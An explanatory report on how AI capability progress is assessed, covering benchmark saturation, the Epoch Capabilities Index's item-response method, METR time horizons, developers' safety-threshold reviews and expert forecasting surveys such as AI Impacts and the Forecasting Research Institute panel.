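# How reliable are assessments of AI capability progress, and what happens to dissenting assessments?

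## What an assessment of AI progress is, and who makes it

An assessment of AI progress is a judgement about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. AI developers assess their own models, outside research groups also assess them, and forecasting organisations collect judgements from panels of experts. Assessments now have readers well outside the field. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that one chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has devoted readers among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Some developers have also tied their safety rules to assessments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written policy that requires it to address whether its models have crossed certain levels of ability.

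Most assessments start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and assessors use it to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon that someone wants to know about, a task that stands in for it, and a metric for scoring the answers. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. A claim about capability is therefore always an inference from the score, and much of the disagreement is about that inference.

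### Level, speed and acceleration

People who talk about "AI progress" may be asking how capable a model is, how fast capability is rising, or whether the rise is itself speeding up. An answer to one of these doesn't settle the others. Suppose three developers each release one model a year, and suppose a fair scale exists on which to score the models. (The numbers are invented.)

| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score | 2026 score | Latest gain | Latest gain ÷ earlier gain |
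|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 150 | 160 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 110 | 116 | 128 | 12 | 2.0 |
| C | 120 | 140 | 154 | 14 | 0.7 |

A has the most capable model. C is improving fastest, although its progress has slowed. B has the weakest model and is the only one of the three speeding up. The last column gives the slope ratio, which is the recent rate of rise divided by the earlier rate. Assessors read a value above 1 as a sign of acceleration.

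Acceleration is also by far the hardest of these to establish, because measurement errors accumulate. If each score in the table had an independent error of about 3 points, the gain between two models would have an error of about 4 points, and the change from one gain to the next would have an error of about 7. B's gain grew by only 6 points, which is less than that error. An assessor could therefore be quite sure that B's newest model beats its oldest and still have no good evidence that B is speeding up.

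METR charts the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 landed above the earlier trend, and many people took that as a sign of acceleration. But the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so there were few tasks left that could put an upper bound on its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, rightly concluded that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much, or therefore whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

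Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. If time horizons go from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, the gains in hours keep growing while the doubling time stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a widely used capability score, notes that when it launched the score, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, the same models would show a steady climb in points and an exponential climb in hours.

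The answer can also depend on which models an assessor includes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can make a case for a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He thinks that case fails once the assessor includes the company's unreleased models, which outsiders do not normally see.

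### Who produces the evidence

A composite score is one number per model, computed from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI produces the best-known public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method that infers each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Differences between models and changes in the slope of scores over time are meaningful, so people use these scores to look for acceleration. Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds unpublished benchmarks and is not comparable with the public one. Developers use composite scores to track their own trends, and outside analysts use them to extrapolate.

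Expert surveys and forecasts collect people's judgments instead of testing models. The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every month to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, rather than simply predicting when it would arrive. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. Such forecasts suit people in government or business who must plan years ahead,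 because scores on today's models are of limited help to them.

Developers' internal review draws on unreleased models, internal test results, and staff who work with the models every day, which outsiders mostly lack. Its formal product is a threshold determination, a finding on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer has said in advance would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a process in which specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. One threshold it covers is for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling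 the pace.

That second condition makes a safety rule depend on both acceleration and its cause. More staff or computing power could also speed a company up, and Anthropic wants the threshold to count only AI's own contribution. A benchmark result alone can't show how large that contribution is.

A company relies on internal review to decide what safeguards its model needs. Everyone else relies on that review too, because developers have been the main source of detail about the technology and its risks, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. External review partly reduces this dependence. A developer gives an outside body some unpublished evidence, and the body publishes its own view. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers access to internal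 data and kept the right to redact non-public information from the published text.

The three kinds of evidence overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict METR's time horizons, and Anthropic consults a composite score in its internal review. Agreement among all three is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### From test results to judgement

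In principle, a developer could settle a threshold determination with tests alone, and for some years developers relied heavily on them. Tests are no longer enough because of saturation, the point at which leading models score so high on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models master the easy items first, so as a test ages, fewer of its items separate a good model from a better one. The scoring is still correct, but the scores carry less information, so test-makers have to keep building new tests.

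*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines an index of benchmark saturation. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error of that gap to get a ratio, R. The index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks studied showed high or very high saturation, including 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old.

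This count depends partly on how the index treats test size. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, this default gives an index of 0.95, or "very high" saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.38, which they would call "moderate". When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking barely changed, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The index can also be high when the top models have similar scores well below full marks, which may mean only that progress on that test has stalled for now. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that many tests stop separating the best models while still new. The list of retired tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*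 is consistent with this, since by late 2026 it included Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, both built from very hard academic questions.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety assessments because developers had used the tests to show that models fell short of a threshold. Anthropic had treated a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" evidence. A model that failed them lacked skills it would need before it could speed up AI research much, so it could not have reached the threshold. Passing them does not show that a model has reached it, because the tests cannot measure how far a model's skills exceed the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview passed the human performance marks on all of them, and Anthropic wrote that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short. The remaining evidence was trends in composite scores, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking",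 and the reports of staff, which it called inherently subjective. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the company's finding on an earlier model already rested mainly on a staff survey, for the same reason.

People are writing harder tests, so some progress can still be measured. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of professional and research work released in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Harder tests make it possible to tell models apart again, but they don't guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee notes, and much paid work is none of these. Even if a model's score on such a test rose from 12% to 90%, it could still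 be unclear whether the model can do a researcher's job. The full title of a METR update published the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Two ways of being too optimistic

When a finding depends on judgement, it matters whether the judges tend to err high or low, and the word "over-optimism" can mean either. An investor who wrongly believes that AI can already do most office work is over-optimistic about the technology and has put its capability too high. A safety officer who is too sure that a model has not reached a dangerous level is over-optimistic about the risk and has put the model's capability too low. In this report, an overestimate is a judgement that puts AI capability or progress above what later evidence shows, and an underestimate is one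 that puts it below.

Commentators accuse assessors of both overestimating and underestimating AI progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overestimate the length of real research task that AI can complete, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises the possibility of an underestimate. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These criticisms can both be right, since a model that fails at many ordinary research tasks might still speed up its developer's work substantially.

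METR's view there is an example of a minority assessment, which is a judgement held by fewer than half of those asked, or by a reviewer who disagrees with the official finding. The term covers both a lone staff member who thinks a model has reached a threshold and a lone forecaster who thinks the whole panel is too excited. A minority assessment may be right or wrong. When a test could settle the matter, a dissenter could point to the result. Now that the tests are saturated, a dissenting judgement and an official one may rest on much the same sort of evidence, and how an institution handles dissent starts to affect how reliable its findings are.

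By November 2026 the three kinds of evidence were hard to reconcile. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed that spring, still expected AGI to be more than two decades away. Naam looked at how models performed on work inside the companies and saw slower improvement than the benchmark trends implied. Some of the disagreement arises because the assessments address different questions, since a company can speed up while AGI stays distant, but some of it is real. Outsiders can recompute the public composite scores, panels include people who do not work for the companies concerned, and developers have seen the unreleased models. The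 positions differ on which of these kinds of evidence should count most when they conflict.

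## The case for composite benchmark scores

The case for composite scores starts from saturation, when models score too close to the top of a benchmark for it to separate them. Similarly, two poor models will both score about 0% even if one is much better than the other. A benchmark can therefore separate two models only while both score somewhere in between. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and most recent ones have lasted no more than two, so a chart of a single benchmark is too short to show whether progress has sped up. Often two models have also not taken the same test.

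Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address both problems by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Old, easy tests separate the weaker models and new, hard ones separate the stronger, so the trend can continue after any single test saturates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes the ECI as a shared measure for AI companies' safety rules, similarly argues that a composite score does not saturate as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated. Ho and colleagues work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Epoch AI alone owns the index, and it publishes the code.

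### The equation behind the score

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises in a straight line with its capability, except where the test is far too hard for it (the score stays at 0%) or far too easy (it stays at 100%). Smoothing the two corners gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the same for every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise around that midpoint. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

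Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI's scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating closely matched models, while WeirdML works over a wider range of capability.

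The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Testers normally apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because they could find only the average score for many of them. That let them include many more tests, but it also means that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in the result, without adding any new data.

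They also tried the straight line with its sharp corners left in, and it predicted held-back scores about as well as the smooth curve, so the data give little reason to prefer either shape.

### A worked example

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 2. A has a difficulty of 0 and B a difficulty of 2. The equation gives these expected scores for a model of capability 1 and for its successor of capability 2:

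| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model of capability 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Model of capability 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Gain | 10 points | 38 points |

After the same one-unit step, someone who followed only A would think that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who followed only B would see the score more than quadruple.

The example also shows why a nearly saturated test contributes so little. An error of one percentage point in the stronger model's score on A would shift the capability estimated from that score by roughly 0.3 units. The same error on B would shift the estimate by only 0.02 units, because near 50% a small change in capability makes a large difference to the score. The fitting method accounts for this without hand-set weights. Changing a model's estimated capability hardly changes its predicted score on a test it has almost mastered, so its other scores largely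 determine the estimate.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

In the example, all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes were known, but in practice analysts must estimate them from the scores alone. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard program to adjust all the numbers together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores were as small as possible. A mild penalty discouraged extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

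Scores alone don't determine the scale, though. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty in the worked example would leave every predicted score unchanged, since only the differences matter. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also change nothing. As with a temperature scale, someone has to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues did this by fixing one benchmark, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Their estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks as the anchor.

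Once one benchmark's difficulty and slope are fixed, analysts can use models that took several tests to place the other benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an analyst fixes benchmark A at difficulty 0 and slope 2 and knows nothing about benchmark B. Two models have taken both tests. Their scores on A, 88% and 98%, put them at capabilities 1 and 2. On B they scored 12% and 50%. The 50% score means that B's difficulty is 2, and the drop to 12% at one unit less capability means that its slope is also 2. A third model takes only B and scores 88%, which puts it at capability 3. A fourth takes only A and scores 50%, which puts it at 0. The analyst can conclude that the third model is three units ahead of the fourth, although they have no test in common.

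Real scores contain errors, so the fit estimates each benchmark's position from all the overlaps at once rather than from a single pair of models. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may be linked only through several other models and tests, and each link adds some uncertainty. This is why Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The ECI's method makes much less difference when every model has been run on every test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts the method to rank AI agents on its own tasks, and the ranking is almost the same as one by simple pass rate. Joining benchmarks matters most when most of the possible results are missing, as in Epoch AI's data.

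### Evidence that the scale measures something

Fitting an equation to benchmark results produces a score for every model even if the scores are meaningless, so the case for composite scores needs evidence that wasn't used in the fit. Ho and colleagues estimated their scores without using release dates or information about computing power. The scores of the leading models still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

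They also checked the scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62%. One of them, the mathematics test FrontierMath, reached 97%, but with only about ten models. By this formula, a rise of 0.55 units a year means time horizons double about every four months. The result is good evidence that the scale captures something wider than skill at any one test. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with their own scoring rules, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary work.

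The trend does not depend on a few particular benchmarks either. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

A more worrying possibility is that developers train their models to do well on the tests they advertise. To check, Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ten that they had not, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate above. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, however, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Epoch AI accepts that such training can inflate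 a model's ECI, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of it.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, provides an outside check on the ECI. It measured the gap between models in ECI points, then repeated the analysis with the ECI's main rival, Artificial Analysis' index, which covered 55% of the papers. The effects in its first two hypotheses kept the same direction. Both indices draw on benchmarks, so they could still share the same blind spots.

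*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that METR ties capability to human working time, a quantity that has meaning outside AI. The ECI isn't tied to any such quantity, which lets it combine many more benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret.

### How the public index works now

The public index rescales the paper's capability scores so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 1.81 to 130 and GPT-5 goes from 2.65 to 150. One unit in the paper is therefore worth about 24 points on the index. GPT-4.5, at 2.09 in the paper, converts to about 137, close to the 137.6 that Epoch AI listed in September 2026. The paper's 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory ten points are as impressive at 140 as at 100, although that depends on the assumed curve being right.

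Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the index had 41 by June 2026. It looks for new benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and includes older ones so that the scale covers a wide range of difficulty. The scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only favorable results, but the other two sources partly correct for this because they include results regardless of outcome. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest.

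In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the statistical model behind the ECI. According to its *Our latest work*, it did so to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly. The paper's method finds one best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new method is Bayesian and generates thousands of complete sets of values, in which sets that fit the scores better appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average across these sets, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. To compare two models, an analyst can count how often one scores higher than the other across the sets. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors shift both models together.

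The entry requirement has also become stricter. A model used to need results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI says the new method requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that sets random guessing to zero. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too. The change is sensible because, as the worked example shows, four scores of 98% would give very little information about where a model belongs on the scale.

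The new version no longer needs an anchor benchmark. Instead, it sets the zero point and the size of the unit by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. Epoch AI then converts every set of values to the public scale, which is defined by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Because the program fits all the values at once, new results can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

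### Detecting an acceleration

A long series of scores on one scale lets researchers look for changes in the speed of AI progress. To test how well this works, Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which they knew when progress sped up. A typical simulation contained 600 models released between 2020 and 2030. Capability rose steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. Thirty benchmarks became harder at a constant rate throughout. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise, and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%.

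They then tried to recover the acceleration from the scores alone. They estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. They counted an acceleration as detected if this ratio passed a threshold. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, they detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much quicker to detect. Noise had a far larger effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

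The false alarms are a serious weakness. In simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real doubling happened in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, then over 100 periods it would correctly flag 10 doublings and wrongly flag about 34, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method, together with other evidence, to decide when to investigate further.

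In the real data from 2023 onwards, progress sped up in April 2024. The leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from earlier years reduced the factor to about 1.7 and moved the acceleration to mid-2024.

Given the false-alarm rate, that result would not be convincing alone, but growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models from December 2021 to December 2025, finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace rose from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Both measures show that progress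 sped up in 2024, but they differ considerably on how much.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to the early part of each record and compares how well they predict the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a purpose-built mathematics index, curves with an acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. Two separate straight lines did best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis cannot determine a precise growth rate.

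A fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2 results, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such work. The record also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it may be too short to show a change.

Epoch AI reported in early September 2026 that the highest ECI score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The public index therefore supports the claim that AI is improving faster than it did in 2023, but it does not show a further acceleration in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

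The April 2024 date is five months too early to match the release of the first reasoning models, but the shape of the fitted line may explain the gap. In September 2024 OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model released that month. A continuous line with one bend cannot jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher level.

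A line with one bend also poorly describes the acceleration that many people most want to detect. If AI systems took over more and more of the research that improves them, progress would speed up gradually, with no single starting date. Epoch AI acknowledges this and calls for methods that test directly for continuous acceleration.

### Thin data at the top and one number for everything

Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks. When every model scores close to 0%, an analyst can tell that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of such tests somewhat, which could also raise the estimated capability of the first models to make progress on them.

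The uncertainty in these scores is large compared with the differences between leading models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which predates the Bayesian method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Each interval is about as wide as five months of progress. The table does not firmly establish which of the two is more capable, although both are clearly ahead of GPT-5. A composite score is much better evidence of a two-year trend than of how much the latest release improved.

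Ho and colleagues say the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability is false, but they kept it to see how well the simplest version would work. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, a single number explained 71% of the variation in results on average. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found a second dimension of ability in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

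Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its own field.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defends using a single composite score to measure how fast capability is changing. A safety rule about acceleration depends on that speed, so benchmarks can be useful even if they leave out important parts of real-world performance. This argument is good as long as progress on the omitted parts speeds up and slows down with the rest. The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose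 answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

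## The case for expert surveys and forecasting panels

People can weigh evidence that nobody has turned into a test, such as how often a model wastes engineers' time or how slowly hospitals buy software. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, has asked them when machines will be able to fold laundry, perform surgery and write a bestselling novel, questions that composite scores do little to answer.

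Researchers can also score forecasts against outcomes. If someone gives a 30% chance of an event by the end of 2025, the outcome will count for or against that forecast, whereas a benchmark score isn't a prediction until somebody extrapolates from it. And by repeatedly asking the same people the same question, researchers can see how opinion responds to new evidence.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the AI Impacts surveys and makes a fairly modest case for them. AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses are among the best informed available. But the researchers are not trained forecasters, and experts in other subjects have often forecast badly.

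### How AI Impacts asks and averages

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. To keep the survey short, it gave each person only some of the questions. Each respondent judged four of 39 specific tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

Two questions concerned human-level performance in general. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions are about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the technology.

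Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points using the gamma distribution, which is suited to waiting times, and then averaged the curves. The published "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Averaging curves gives a different result from reporting the middle respondent. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities that HLMI will have arrived (the numbers are invented):

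| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| Average | 21% | 53% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The average and the median are fairly close for 2050, but for 2030 the average is twice the median because A's high estimate raises the average and not the median. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The typical researcher's own 10% date may therefore be later than 2027.

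AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can analyse them with other methods. Tom Adamczewski did so for the 2023 data in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and released his code.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. The results were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The 2024 dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Grace and colleagues.

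| Survey | Researchers | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2016 researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away, and in 2024 they put it 18 years away. Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the 32 it moved later.

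AI Impacts also asks about acceleration directly. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. In 2016, the figures were 67% and 10%. These answers are some evidence of a long acceleration, but they could also reflect people remembering recent advances better.

### Who replies

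About 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. These rates are normal for a survey of this size. One analysis that Grace and colleagues cite found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys, but implied a rate near 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

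A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Researchers with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation. When they checked for bias, they found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates. In 2023, 95% of those who responded finished the survey, and more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so few seem to have dropped out when they reached the more dramatic topics. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

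These checks are evidence that neither enthusiasts nor alarmists dominated the sample. However, the 85% who did not respond may still hold different opinions for reasons unrelated to anything AI Impacts could observe.

The 2024 survey may not have invited some of the best-informed people. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers think it probably underweights staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't change who is invited.

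### What a change of wording does

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. It gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"). It gives the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks for the probabilities. The answers should match, but in 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

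The difference between "tasks" and "occupations" is much larger. Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labor 69 years later than HLMI. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on labor, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking of a hard case first could easily have led them to give a later date. The curve-fitting may also contribute. Fixed-years respondents are usually asked about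 dates no more than 50 years away, so for them a 50% date 93 years away depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, although neither date is a precise estimate. The change between surveys is better evidence than the dates themselves because AI Impacts asked the questions in much the same way each time, so a bias in the wording should affect every survey similarly. The shift between 2022 and 2023 was also statistically significant among respondents who were given fixed probabilities. Even the framing that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined figure in 2022.

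### The same people every month

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so some of the change between surveys could come from different people answering. One remedy is to survey the same people again. Zhang and colleagues (2022) recontacted earlier respondents as part of a late 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The Forecasting Research Institute also returns to the same people in its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. It calls each set of questions a wave.

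The Forecasting Research Institute selects panellists for their standing in a field, instead of writing to everyone who has published. It counted 339 experts when it launched the panel publicly in November 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 who answered that autumn's questions on science and medicine: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered. The experts' turnout was far better than AI Impacts gets, but they had already agreed to join a three-year panel, so much of the self-selection happened earlier.

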